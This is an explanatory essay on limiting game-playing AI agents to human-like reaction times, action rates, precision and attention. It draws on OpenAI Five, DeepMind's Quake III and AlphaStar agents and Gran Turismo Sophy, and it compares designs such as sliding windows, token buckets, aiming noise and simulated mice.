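OpenAI Five's delay came largely from an effort to save computing power. The agent observed Dota 2 every fourth frame, and the game kept running while the network chose an action, which was carried out four frames after the observation. The agent therefore responded to an event five frames later if it happened just before an observation, and eight frames later if it happened just after one. At 30 frames a second, its reaction time ranged from 167 to 267 milliseconds and averaged 217.

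Berner and colleagues compare the agent's reaction time with a typical human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, though they believe people react more slowly during a real game. They could not find reliable figures for Dota 2 professionals. In the choice experiment by Woods and colleagues, people took 550 milliseconds to decide between two buttons, so the agent was probably much faster than its opponents at any response that required a decision.

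The agent could not react faster when it mattered, because its reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game. It could choose the exact frame within each group of four on which to act, but it never learned to use this option. Berner and colleagues did not report how the agent would have played with a longer delay, so its win over the world champions doesn't show how much its reaction speed contributed.

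### Slower and less accurate agents in Quake III

DeepMind tested its Quake III Arena agents separately for accuracy and reaction time. They played capture the flag, in which each team tries to carry the other's flag home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The agents saw the same screen as a human player and acted through a simulated gamepad.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) compares how quickly agents and humans responded to an opponent who had just appeared. By one measure, agents took 258 milliseconds and humans 559. The agents' tagging accuracy was 80 per cent and the humans' 48 per cent, although humans were much better at long range. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often,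 but still more often than humans. The researchers did not retrain the agents with the reduced accuracy, and agents trained that way might have won more often.

The researchers later trained new agents that received each observation 267 milliseconds late. Intermediate players won 12 per cent of their *Capture the Flag* games against these agents, strong players won 21 per cent, and testers employed to find exploitable weaknesses won 30 per cent (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). In the 2018 study, two professional games testers had won 25 per cent of their games against undelayed agents after twelve hours of practice. The delay therefore seems to have made little difference to such testers, though the two results may come from different conditions.

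If the lag was added to the original 258 milliseconds, the new agents took about 525 milliseconds to respond to an opponent, nearly as long as the humans. They tagged opponents about as often as humans did but picked up, captured and recovered flags more often, as one would expect if they won through teamwork and positioning. This is encouraging for a designer even though the agents still won, because the delay was meant only to remove their advantage in reflexes.

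### Gran Turismo with and without retraining

Adding a delay after training can make an agent perform much worse. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent that reacted in about 4 milliseconds. The researchers didn't slow it down for the comparison with human drivers because they didn't consider slow human reactions part of the challenge of autonomous racing. When they added a delay after training, the agent lost 0.3 seconds a lap at 50 milliseconds and 1.4 seconds at 100, because it braked too late for the sharpest curve and touched the wall. At 150 milliseconds it often hit the edge of the track and lost more than six seconds. The researchers suggested that repeating the training with the delay might be enough to fix this.

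Results from a later agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, support that suggestion. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) let it act ten times a second and maintained, in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, that this rate gave it no particular advantage over professionals. A referee objected in Nature's *Peer Review File* that "frequency in decisions is not the same as latency" and asked for a test with a delay of 250 milliseconds. According to the news article *Sony ai gran turismo driving gt sophy nature paper*, Sophy could respond in 23 to 30 milliseconds. This presumably excludes the wait for the next decision, which averages 50 milliseconds at ten decisions a second. The researchers trained versions with reaction times of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three set superhuman lap times.

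The two agents differ in more than their training, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. It still suggests that adding a delay to a finished agent is a poor way to test the limit. If performance drops sharply, this shows only that the agent was never trained with a delay, and retraining may recover most of the loss.

A solo lap is also unusually easy for a delayed agent. Sophy received a map of the track covering roughly the next six seconds of driving, and nothing unexpected happens when there are no other cars, so it can decide when to brake long before it reaches the corner. A delay should matter more when a rival brakes early or swerves, and lap times do not measure that.

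A delay of 250 milliseconds may also be too short to match human reactions. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), which compares driverless racing cars with human drivers, cites reaction times of about 330 milliseconds for elite racing drivers who press a button when they see a signal, and 600 to 700 milliseconds for people driving a car. It adds that drivers may react much faster when they know the track, so they too gain from anticipation.

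### AlphaStar's two delays

The reaction time of the October 2019 version of AlphaStar had a fixed part and a part that the agent controlled. The fixed part was about 110 milliseconds, the time it took to send an observation to the network, choose an action and carry it out. Vinyals and colleagues report that this delay occurred in real-time matches but not in training.

The other part was a wait that the agent chose. With every action, the network specified how many game steps, of about 45 milliseconds each, should pass before its next observation. The wait averaged about 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds. The agent received no new information during the wait, so it could not react to an unexpected attack until the wait ended.

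An event is equally likely to occur at any moment during a wait. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, the next observation would come 185 milliseconds after the event on average, and the reaction time would be about 295 milliseconds. Adding the two averages counts the whole wait and gives 480 milliseconds, which sounds slower than a person.

The average is also a poor guide to how quickly the agent reacts in fights, because the agent can choose short waits when speed is most valuable. Suppose that in a ten-minute game it waits 90 milliseconds between observations during 45 seconds of fighting, and 500 milliseconds the rest of the time. It makes 500 observations in the fights and 1,110 outside them, so its average wait is 373 milliseconds, almost exactly the published figure. Yet it reacts in about 155 milliseconds during fights and 360 outside them. The cap on actions would limit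 how many commands it could send in the fights without delaying the first one.

These figures are invented, and AlphaStar may have behaved quite differently. It first learned how long to wait from human games, and the penalty for departing from human play discouraged large changes. But reinforcement learning rewarded winning, so it would favour short waits wherever they helped. Vinyals and colleagues published the overall distribution of waits without separating fights from quiet periods. An outsider would need the distribution for fights alone to judge whether the agent's reactions were human.

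A designer can avoid the problem by sending every observation through a fixed queue. The agent may still choose to wait longer, but it can't react faster than the queue allows.

### One long delay instead of every other limit

After AlphaStar's first matches, one commenter proposed replacing all the limits on the agent with a single delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds. The commenter argued that very fast and accurate clicking would help the agent much less if every command arrived about half a second late. The agent would have to act on uncertain predictions and would rely more on plans that play out over seconds or minutes. Designers would also have only one number to set, instead of measuring and balancing speed, precision, attention and other limits. The commenter wanted games with interesting strategy, even if the agent's limits did not match a human's.

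A long delay would weaken some of the tactics that spectators objected to. An agent with instant reactions can pull each damaged unit out of a battle just before it dies. If the enemy suddenly concentrates its fire and destroys a unit within 300 milliseconds, an agent with a 450-millisecond delay can't save it.

An agent can foresee many events in a battle and make up for a delay by sending its commands early. Suppose a unit has 80 health and loses 20 a second, and the agent wants to withdraw it when it has 10 left, after 3.5 seconds. With a delay of 450 milliseconds, the agent can send the command after 3.05 seconds. AlphaStar's exact data on health and weapon timing would make such predictions easy to learn. The delay therefore protects an opponent only to the extent that the agent can't predict what the opponent will do.

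A delay also doesn't limit how many commands the agent sends. The Smash Bros. agents that faced Professor Pro sent up to 1,800 actions a minute despite reacting at human speed. In StarCraft, a delayed agent could still give separate orders to dozens of units in several places at once if it had predicted which orders they would need.

Delaying the agent's reactions also leaves its precision intact. Commands aimed at stationary units and buildings land exactly where the agent sends them, however late they arrive. Moving targets are harder to hit with a command aimed at a point on the map, but AlphaStar could target a unit instead of a location, and that command stays valid if the unit moves.

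The proposed half-second delay would also make the agent slower than people at simple responses, since a player waiting for one particular event can react in about 200 milliseconds. The agent's action rate and accuracy would still be superhuman. This mismatch matters in a contest meant to be fair, but not if the only goal is interesting strategy.

None of the game experiments tested a delay as long as the proposal's. The longest was 333 milliseconds, in the Atari games, and agents in Quake III and Gran Turismo were superhuman with delays of about 250 milliseconds. A longer delay might limit an agent more, since prediction errors build up with each further step. But a designer still has to limit the number of orders to stop an agent from using good predictions to issue hundreds of well-timed ones.

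## Capping how often the agent acts

A rate cap limits how many actions an agent may take in a given period, which can prevent the large number of well-timed orders that a delay still permits. Both versions of AlphaStar had a rate cap. In the December 2018 matches, the agent could stay within its cap and still issue orders in battle faster than human professionals appear to.

### The caps of December 2018

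DeepMind applied four caps at once, each with its own averaging window. Oriol Vinyals said after the matches that DeepMind took the values from human statistics and consulted TLO and Blizzard about them. When the agent exceeded a cap, the software dropped the extra actions.

| Averaging window | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
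| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The longer windows stop the agent from acting at its top speed for long. If it took 50 actions every five seconds, it would reach 600 in a minute, twice what the last cap allows. But it could keep up that pace for ten seconds before the 15-second cap made it pause, which may be long enough to decide a battle.

The caps do not restrict how the agent spaces its actions within a five-second window. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted on every step would use its 50 actions in 2.25 seconds, a rate of about 1,330 APM. If it then did nothing for the remaining 2.75 seconds, its average over the window would be exactly 600 APM. The real agent was probably a little slower, because its network took about 50 milliseconds to choose an action.

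DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 APM in its matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These averages cover whole games, including long quiet stretches, so they are a poor measure of how fast anyone acted in battle. Spectators saw the game's own counter rise above 1,000 APM during some battles. Vinyals replied that StarCraft II counts certain actions more than once, while the caps applied to the agent's actions as DeepMind's software counted them. The on-screen readings therefore do not prove that the agent broke its caps.

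### How the agent spent its actions

Replay files list every command in a game, so Korzekwa could check what each player was doing at top speed. In the second game between AlphaStar and MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. Their peaks over five-second periods were 495 and 615 APM, so MaNa was faster by both measures.

MaNa reached his peak action rate early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. Korzekwa suggests MaNa may have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its units into MaNa's base while keeping them close together, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units and lifted others off the ground to disable them. Once most of his army was gone, it attacked his workers. It also issued a few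 orders to keep production going at its own base.

A rate of 495 APM over five seconds is about 41 actions, which is within the cap of 50 if the replay software counted actions as DeepMind did. Korzekwa writes that the agent "seems to reserve a substantial portion of its limited actions budget" for critical moments. Optimisation would produce this pattern, because an extra action is more useful in a battle than in a quiet minute. Imitation of human players is a less likely explanation, because the professionals in his sample tended to reach their highest rates outside combat.

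To find out how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 replays of professional matches, each with at least one player whom users of a StarCraft forum had named as exceptionally fast. Outside combat, these players often peaked at 550 to 600 APM over five seconds. In combat, most peaks were between 200 and 350, with a few much higher.

The human players' highest peaks in combat all included orders to train units or repeated clicks. Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute (APM) with combat orders alone. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and over 500 on six of those. In every game it won against MaNa, its peak was just under 500 APM or higher.

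A human's 600 APM can be very different from an agent's. Serral, one of the best players at the time, kept up that rate for ten seconds, but about a third of his 100 actions came from holding down a key to turn a group of larvae into new units. With modified computer settings, a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, which counts as over 6,000 APM. Korzekwa also added pointless clicks to his own play, which raised his average from 50 to 130 APM, and he did about as well as before.

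His analysis has several weaknesses. He judged by eye whether players were mainly fighting, and he does not consider himself an expert on the game. His software also placed some events a few seconds away from where they happened, which is a serious error because each measurement covers only five seconds. The AlphaStar figures come from five games against one opponent. Even so, the gap between the agent's peaks in combat and the usual human peaks is probably too large for these errors to explain.

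Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the result, and that it probably won through speed. MaNa also believed that the agent beat him because of its mechanics. Nobody replayed the matches with a lower cap, so it is not known how AlphaStar would have done at a human pace.

One player who commented on Korzekwa's analysis argued that a person can click on predetermined spots fast enough to control units individually, but can't work out the right orders at that speed. If so, a cap based on finger speed is too loose, and should instead reflect how many useful decisions a person can make in a battle.

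### Twenty-two actions in five seconds

For the version that played on Battle.net in 2019, DeepMind lowered the cap from 50 to 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds. The new cap works out to an average of 264 actions per minute (APM), fairly close to 215 APM, the lowest combat peak that Korzekwa found for a professional who won.

The new cap also lets an agent bunch its actions within the window. An agent that acted on every 45-millisecond step would use all 22 actions in 0.99 seconds, again at about 1,330 APM, and would then have to wait about four seconds. AlphaStar had a processing delay of about 110 milliseconds in live matches. If it had to finish one action before starting the next, 22 actions would take 2.4 seconds, at about 545 APM. If the processing could overlap, the delay would not prevent the faster burst.

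The size of a possible burst also depends on where the windows begin. Fixed windows follow one another, for example from 0 to 5 seconds and from 5 to 10. An agent could take 22 actions at the end of one window and 22 at the start of the next, or 44 in 1.98 seconds. A sliding window prevents this by counting the actions in the previous five seconds whenever the agent tries to act.

The phrase "per 5-s window", used by Vinyals and colleagues, could mean either a fixed or a sliding window. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that the agent could never take more than 22 actions within five seconds, and that longer windows kept its average rate reasonable. Taken literally, this describes a sliding window, because fixed windows would sometimes allow 44 actions in five seconds across a boundary. But the evidence is a journalist's account of an interview, not a specification. DeepMind published replays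 of the Battle.net games, so an outsider could look for any five seconds containing more than 22 non-duplicate actions, but would first have to reproduce DeepMind's way of counting.

Vinyals and colleagues also measured the actions of AlphaStar and human players with StarCraft II's own counters. In the table, the peak is the 99.9th percentile, the rate that a player exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

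| Race | Player | Average APM | Peak APM | Average EPM | Peak EPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 554 | 183 | 487 |
| Terran | Humans | 260 | 789 | 174 | 671 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 537 | 187 | 503 |
| Protoss | Humans | 234 | 907 | 165 | 739 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 823 | 211 | 655 |
| Zerg | Humans | 317 | 1,663 | 205 | 1,259 |

With all three races, AlphaStar took fewer actions than humans on average but more effective ones. Between 81 and 92 per cent of its actions were effective, compared with 65 to 71 per cent for humans.

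The agent's peak action rates were well below the human ones, even counting only effective actions, but some human peaks probably have little to do with fighting. The highest human rate with Zerg was 4,166 effective actions per minute (EPM), or about 69 a second. Nobody can press separate keys that fast, but holding down a key could produce that rate, because each repeat turns another larva into a unit and so counts as an effective action.

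Combat rates would be a better comparison. Korzekwa found a top rate of 380 APM, outside combat, in the mid-2019 replays that players attributed to AlphaStar. He studied these replays less thoroughly than the earlier matches, but they are consistent with TLO's opinion that the new version did not feel superhuman. The lower cap seems to have removed most of the bursts that spectators had complained about, though it still allowed some fast bursts.

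### Raising and lowering the cap

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much the cap affected playing strength by training agents with different caps. They used one map and only Protoss-against-Protoss games. They rated each agent from 11,000 games on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and the built-in elite opponent scores 603.

| Cap compared with AlphaStar's | Actions in five seconds | Rating |
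|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Very low caps weakened agents. Vinyals recalled that early agents trained with very low APM did not control individual units in battle. But an agent limited to about one action every two seconds still rated far above the elite opponent, and AlphaStar lost only 4 points when its cap was halved.

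Raising the cap also weakened the agent, which Vinyals and colleagues did not expect. The agent without a cap rated 148 points below the one with the normal cap, which means it would win about 30 per cent of games between them. They suggest that a fast agent may spend its training refining its control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. If that control wins games early in training, the agent may have little reason to try anything else.

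The experiment does not rule out other explanations. All the agents trained for the same number of steps, so an agent that acted more often may have used more steps per game and played fewer games. The test opponents had also trained under the normal cap, so an agent trained at high speed, which mostly practised against equally fast copies of itself, may have been less prepared for these slower opponents.

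Every opponent was a program, so the ratings don't show that speed is useless against people, who can't respond to a burst as quickly as another agent can. The uncapped agent might also have overtaken the others with longer training. The most useful result for a designer is the tie between 11 and 22 actions, which suggests that DeepMind could have set a much stricter cap without making the agent noticeably weaker, at least in this setting.

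AlphaStar's normal cap also had no effect on the results when Vinyals and colleagues applied different caps to copies of the policy that only imitated humans and had them play each other. A cap can therefore look harmless when tested on an imitation policy and start to matter only once reinforcement learning rewards the agent for acting faster, so the designer needs to repeat the test after that training.

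### Designs for a rate cap

The most common designs can have the same long-run average but allow very different bursts. The table shows the most actions an agent could take in any period of the stated length under each design, with the limit set to 264 actions a minute and assuming the agent can act on every game step.

| Design | 1 second | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
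| Fixed window: 22 in each 5 seconds | 22 | 44 | 44 | 286 |
| Sliding window: 22 in any 5 seconds | 22 | 22 | 22 | 264 |
| Nested sliding windows: 22 in any 5 seconds and 8 in any 1 second | 8 | 16 | 22 | 264 |
| Token bucket: 5 tokens, refilled at 4.4 a second | 9 | 13 | 27 | 269 |
| Minimum gap: 227 milliseconds | 5 | 9 | 22 | 264 |

A **fixed window** is the easiest to build because it needs only a counter that resets every five seconds. But an agent that can learn when the counter resets will gain from saving actions for the boundary, where it can use two windows' allowances in one burst. A **sliding window** prevents this, but the software must store the time of each recent action. That takes little memory at these rates, so there is no good reason to accept the fixed window's double burst.

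**Nested windows** cap the agent's actions over several time spans at once, as DeepMind did in 2018. Only the shortest window limits a burst of actions itself, while the longer ones limit how often the agent can repeat it. DeepMind's shortest window was five seconds, which is a long time in a StarCraft battle. Adding a one-second window would have limited the agent's bursts far more than adding another long one.

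A **token bucket** stores permission to act. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. The number of actions N in any period of T seconds can't exceed the tokens in a full bucket plus those that arrive during the period:

N ≤ b + r · T

With b = 5 and r = 4.4, the agent can take at most 9 actions in any one second, since 5 + 4.4 = 9.4 and actions are whole. The designer can set b from the size of human bursts and r from the rate that people can sustain. The agent can still save unused actions for a battle, but never more than b, however long it has been idle. A designer who also wants no more than 22 actions in any five seconds can choose b = 5 and r = 3.4, because 5 + 3.4 × 5 = 22. This lowers the long-run rate to 204 APM.

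A **minimum gap** requires a fixed time between successive actions, so the agent can't save unused actions for later. DeepMind used this approach before AlphaStar, in 2017 experiments where Vinyals and colleagues let their agents act once every eight game frames. They equated this to about 180 APM and considered it reasonable for intermediate players. A gap long enough to enforce a human average also prevents ordinary human bursts. If the designer shortens the gap to 100 milliseconds to allow bursts, the agent can act at 600 APM for the whole game.

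For a match against a professional, a short minimum gap between actions combined with a cap on actions in a sliding window of several seconds would avoid both problems. The gap prevents the agent from issuing orders on successive game steps, and the window prevents it from keeping up its top speed. Both values should come from replays of people in combat, because statistics from whole games would include the finger exercises and held keys that inflated the human peaks.

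The designer also has to decide what happens to actions over the cap. Dropping them is simple, but an agent that has wasted its allowance may lose an important command. Queuing them preserves the command, but it may run after the situation has changed. The agent can avoid both problems if it observes how much of its allowance remains.

### What counts as one action

A single AlphaStar action specified what to do, which units should do it and where. A person may have to select the units, press a key and click on the target to give the same order. Vinyals and colleagues noted in 2017 that many basic manoeuvres in StarCraft are compound actions. An agent allowed 22 complete orders can therefore do much more than a person allowed 22 key presses and clicks.

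The difference may explain why measurements from Battle.net show peaks of 554 APM for Terran and 537 for Protoss despite a cap of 264 actions a minute. If StarCraft II counted the selection and the order separately, 22 agent actions would appear as 44, or 528 APM over five seconds. Another possible explanation is that the game measured peaks over shorter periods. Vinyals and colleagues say only that converting between the two counts is "non-trivial".

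The same uncertainty affects the 2018 caps. Vinyals said they came from human statistics but did not say how the actions in those statistics were counted. If the figures came from the game's counter and DeepMind applied them to complete orders, the agent was allowed to act more often than the people it was meant to match.

The 2019 cap did not count duplicate actions, so it did not limit the total number of commands. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which concerns StarCraft agents trained from recorded games, describes a "repeat" setting that lets an agent issue some actions up to four times in one game step. If AlphaStar's repeats worked the same way and were exempt from the cap, 22 actions could become 88 commands. People can also repeat a command rapidly by holding down a key, so such repeats are not necessarily unfair.

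Counting only useful commands would also be an imperfect solution. Liquipedia notes that effective APM relies on a strong assumption about which commands are redundant, because it supposes there is one effective way to play. A limiter that exempts repeated orders also needs a rule for near-repeats. If an order to move to a spot one pixel from the last one counts as new, a player who clicks repeatedly with an unsteady hand uses more of the allowance than an agent that clicks exactly the same spot each time.

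In some recent tests, agents play games by writing out their actions as text. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where agents play League of Legends, one response can contain several mouse and keyboard actions, which the software executes in sequence while the game continues. A cap on responses per minute would therefore not limit the number of actions. *GTAGym* (2026) instructs agents in the prompt to perform one aiming operation per turn, but its software doesn't enforce this limit. An agent can send several mouse inputs before it receives a new observation.

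To avoid these gaps, a limiter can count commands as they enter the game, after the software has expanded any repeats or sequences. The designer has to measure human players at the same point and by the same rules. If one agent command does the work of several human inputs, it should count as that many toward the limit.

### Useless clicks copied from humans

In early 2019, Aleksi Pietikäinen proposed an explanation for the loose caps of the first AlphaStar. According to the website Boing Boing, he suspected that the agent had learned from recorded human games to make idle or unnecessary clicks, known as spam clicks, and could not unlearn the habit. Under a strict cap, those clicks would use up the actions it needed for fighting and trying out new tactics, so DeepMind would have had to raise the cap to get a competent agent. The higher cap would have let the agent discover, through reinforcement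 learning, tactics that depended on superhuman bursts of actions.

Parts of this account have support. Vinyals confirmed that the agents often repeated move commands needlessly, and attributed this to imitation. He also recalled that agents with very low APM did not control individual units in battle. This fits the account but does not show that spam clicks were the cause, since an agent with only a few actions might sensibly use all of them on its economy.

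One objection is that if DeepMind knew useless clicks were forcing it to raise the cap, it could easily have removed them from the recordings before training. This makes the hypothesis less likely but does not refute it, because deciding which clicks are useless takes some work, and a team preparing for a match may choose the quickest solution.

A stronger objection is that a click can't be both spam and part of a superhuman manoeuvre. If AlphaStar's bursts were mostly spam, its high APM exaggerated its advantage. But if they were useful orders, the agent had learned to stop spamming when it mattered, and DeepMind could have lowered the cap again. Pietikäinen's account can still be right if DeepMind raised the cap early in development, the agent later turned its wasted clicks into useful ones, and nobody then lowered the cap. No published experiment has tested that sequence.

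Another, simpler explanation is that a cap copied from humans' raw APM is loose for any agent that wastes fewer clicks than they do. DeepMind could therefore have ended up with loose caps even if AlphaStar had never copied humans' spam clicks.

The 2019 results weaken the idea that imitation makes a loose cap necessary. The later agent also began by imitating humans, but it reached Grandmaster with a much lower cap, and more than 80 per cent of its actions were effective. In the ablation, half of that cap was enough. However, the later cap did not count duplicate actions, so repeated clicks no longer used up the allowance. This change may have solved Pietikäinen's problem.

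Readers who discussed the hypothesis suggested two fixes. The first was to clean the recordings of clicks that made no difference to the game, such as a second click on the same spot or an order that the player replaced before the unit had moved. The second was to subtract a small amount of reward for every click. A useless click gains nothing, so in principle even a tiny penalty makes it a bad choice.

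The penalty has to be tiny because a game contains thousands of necessary actions, but a penalty that small may be hard for the learning algorithm to detect among the much larger differences between wins and losses. AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from human play, so it would have pushed the agent back towards the clicks that the new penalty discouraged. Cleaning the recordings avoids this conflict because the imitation policy would never learn the useless clicks.

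Either repair would make the agent faster in practice unless the designer also lowered the cap. Suppose an agent may take 50 actions every five seconds and wastes 15 of them. The other 35 are useful, which comes to 420 useful actions a minute. If training removes the waste and the cap stays the same, the agent can take 50 useful actions every five seconds, or 600 a minute. To keep the agent at its original useful speed, the designer would have to lower the cap to 35 actions every five seconds.

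## Limiting precision, attention and parallel control

An agent that gives no more orders than a professional can still have an advantage if its orders are more precise. AlphaStar sent its commands directly to the game as coordinates and unit identifiers, so it never had to aim a mouse and could not hit the wrong key, as Korzekwa points out. DeepMind acknowledged in January 2019 that the agent's actions "may be more precise" than those of the professionals it beat. According to Scientific American, critics objected to both the agent's precision and its speed.

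### Advantages that remain at human speed

In the interface that Vinyals and colleagues published, an order can target either a unit or a point on the map. The agent names a unit by its identifier, so it cannot miss. It must choose a point from a grid of 256 by 256 cells. If the grid covers a map 150 game units square, each cell is about 0.6 game units wide. On a screen 1,920 pixels across that shows 32 game units, a cell would be about 35 pixels wide. People can click more precisely than that, so Vinyals and colleagues describe the agent as less accurate than humans inside its camera view. Outside the view, a human has to click on the minimap. If the minimap is 250 pixels across, an error of four pixels shifts the target by 2.4 game units, or about four cells.

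The grid makes it slightly harder for the agent to position an army on screen, but it doesn't affect orders to attack a particular unit.

With the same action, the agent can choose any set of its units to carry out the order. Twenty Stalkers give it 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 possible sets. A person usually selects units by dragging a box, and the selected units furthest to the left, right, top and bottom determine which others fall inside. One box can therefore produce at most 6,195 different selections, the number of ways to choose one to four units from twenty. People can also add units one by one or recall a group they saved under a hotkey, but this takes more inputs. AlphaStar did not need these hotkeys, which may be why its replays contain none.

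Exact timing is a smaller advantage, but it adds up. Suppose a unit needs one second between shots and should step back after each one, then fire as soon as its weapon is ready. A person who gives the order to fire 0.15 seconds late each time fires every 1.15 seconds, which is 13 per cent fewer shots. AlphaStar received the exact time until each weapon was ready and could aim for the right 45-millisecond game step. A fixed delay does not remove this advantage, but a randomly varying delay reduces it, because the agent can't predict which step the order will take effect on.

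### The fight on three fronts

Stalkers, which can learn to "blink" (teleport a short distance), normally lose to a large army of Immortals. MaNa had built such an army in one of his December 2018 games, but AlphaStar won by dividing its Stalkers among several fronts and controlling all the groups at the same time. One reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* complained that AlphaStar had handled them "in 3 different places at once".

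Spectators disagreed about which advantage decided the fight. One thought that MaNa could have blinked ten groups of Stalkers just as quickly, but could never have picked those groups out of a dense crowd so precisely. Another thought the number of fronts mattered more than speed. A former semi-professional player thought the controls hardly mattered, and expected an AI with human-like control of a mouse and keyboard to make largely the same moves. Someone else doubted this about the Stalker fight, because a robot that had to look at a screen and cycle through groups to check each unit's health probably couldn't have kept up.

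Counting inputs supports that doubt. To rescue a damaged Stalker on another front, a person has to move the camera, click on the Stalker, press the Blink key and click on a destination. An agent that can select and target freely needs one action. Even under AlphaStar's later cap of 22 actions in five seconds, such an agent could rescue 22 Stalkers, while a person making 22 inputs could rescue five. The gap is smaller on a single front, where the camera can stay still.

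This count does not show how much quick thinking contributed. The December agent could also see all three fronts at once, and nobody replayed the fight with these advantages removed one at a time.

### Aiming error that grows with speed

To make an agent aim, the interface has to accept a point on the screen as the target instead of a unit identifier. The software then shifts that point by a random amount and applies the order to whatever is at the new point, which in a crowded battle may be the wrong unit.

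The size of the error should depend on how fast the agent moves. Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity*, describe a common explanation of Fitts's law, the rule that small or distant targets take longer to hit. Faster movements need stronger signals to the muscles, stronger signals contain more random noise, and the noise scatters the endpoints. One simple version assumes that the spread of endpoints is proportional to speed:

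σ = k · d / t

where σ is the standard deviation of the clicks, d is the distance, t is the time taken and k is a constant that the designer fits to human data.

Suppose k is 1/60 of a second, and the agent clicks on a unit 40 pixels wide and 600 pixels away. The click hits if it lands within 20 pixels of the centre. If the agent takes half a second, it misses about a third of the time, counting only errors along the line of movement and assuming they are normally distributed.

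| Time per click | Spread of clicks | Share that miss | Average clicks per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 second | 10 pixels | 5% | 1.05 |
| 0.50 seconds | 20 pixels | 32% | 1.46 |
| 0.25 seconds | 40 pixels | 62% | 2.61 |

An optimising agent may respond to aiming error by clicking fast and often. If every attempt starts 600 pixels away, five careful one-second clicks produce about 4.8 hits, while twenty hurried clicks in the same five seconds produce 7.7. A cap of 22 actions in five seconds would permit all twenty. Under a cap of 11, hurried clicks would produce only 4.2 hits, and half-second clicks would do best, with 6.8. The designer therefore has to set the aiming error and the rate cap together.

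Misses should also have their normal consequences. In StarCraft, a player who tries to click on an enemy and misses may send a unit walking into the enemy army. If the software simply discards a missed click, the agent loses only one action and has little reason to be careful. A limiter that exempts near-duplicate clicks from the rate cap would reduce even that loss.

A cruder version uses no cursor and bases a click's accuracy only on the time since the previous click. One commenter on AlphaStar's matches suggested scattering a click widely if it came 100 milliseconds after the previous one, and placing it perfectly after ten seconds. This is easy to build, but it scatters a click on a neighbouring unit as widely as one on the far side of the screen.

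### A mouse that has to travel

A simulated mouse makes distance matter. The software stores the cursor's position x and velocity v, and the agent chooses an acceleration a at each step of length Δt:

new v = v + a · Δt

new x = x + new v · Δt

If the acceleration cannot exceed a maximum A, the fastest way to reach a target and stop there is to accelerate for half the distance and brake for the rest, which takes

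t = 2 · √(d / A)

With A set to 9,600 pixels per second squared, a movement of 600 pixels takes at least 0.5 seconds and one of 150 pixels at least 0.25. This formula doesn't include the target's width, so a perfectly controlled mouse would reach a single pixel as quickly as a large building. Adding noise in proportion to the acceleration corrects this, because the agent then has to slow down to hit something small.

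The drawback is the extra computation. A half-second movement takes 11 game steps, so the agent might have to make 11 decisions for one click. Oriol Vinyals said games in which an agent also moved the camera could take two to three times as many actions, and that the computation required was the main reason for leaving the camera out at first. One commenter expected a simulated mouse to lead to much the same play with more computation.

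A design that needs less computation lets the agent choose a destination in a single decision. The software then calculates how long a person would take to move the cursor there, draws a random landing point and blocks other clicks until the cursor arrives. The agent can't change direction halfway.

### Selecting units with a box

The interface can restrict selection by keeping a current selection, as the game does for a human player, and applying every order to it. The agent changes the selection by clicking on a unit, dragging a box, adding units one by one or recalling a saved group. Clicking and dragging should work only within the camera view, and the interface should apply the same aiming error to both corners of a box as to any other click.

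Blinking three scattered Stalkers to the same place then takes five inputs: three clicks to select them, a key press and a click on the destination. If every input counts towards the cap, a limit of 22 actions allows four such manoeuvres instead of 22. The agent also has a reason to save groups before a battle and keep units that belong together in the same place, as people do.

Box selection limits an agent only if no other command lets the agent bypass it. AlphaStar apparently did not exploit its ability to select units freely, and TLO wrote that it had "excellent and precise control" but was better than humans in some respects and worse in others. He could judge only the play he saw, and box selection would also restrict an agent that had learned to exploit free selection.

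### A focus of attention and a charge for switching

A camera view limits which part of the map an agent sees, and a movable focus limits how much of the screen it can take in at once. The agent chooses a point on the screen, and the interface gives it full details of the nearest few objects and only rough positions for the rest. The designer might allow eight objects and one movement of the focus every 0.2 seconds. The agent would then need almost 13 seconds to read the details of 512 objects, the most that AlphaStar could receive in a single observation.

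The right number of objects to let an agent track is uncertain, because human tracking limits vary with the scene. Experts may also see a familiar formation as one thing, which a count of separate objects would not reflect. The agent can partly make up for the restriction by remembering what it saw earlier, but in a fast battle some of that information will be out of date.

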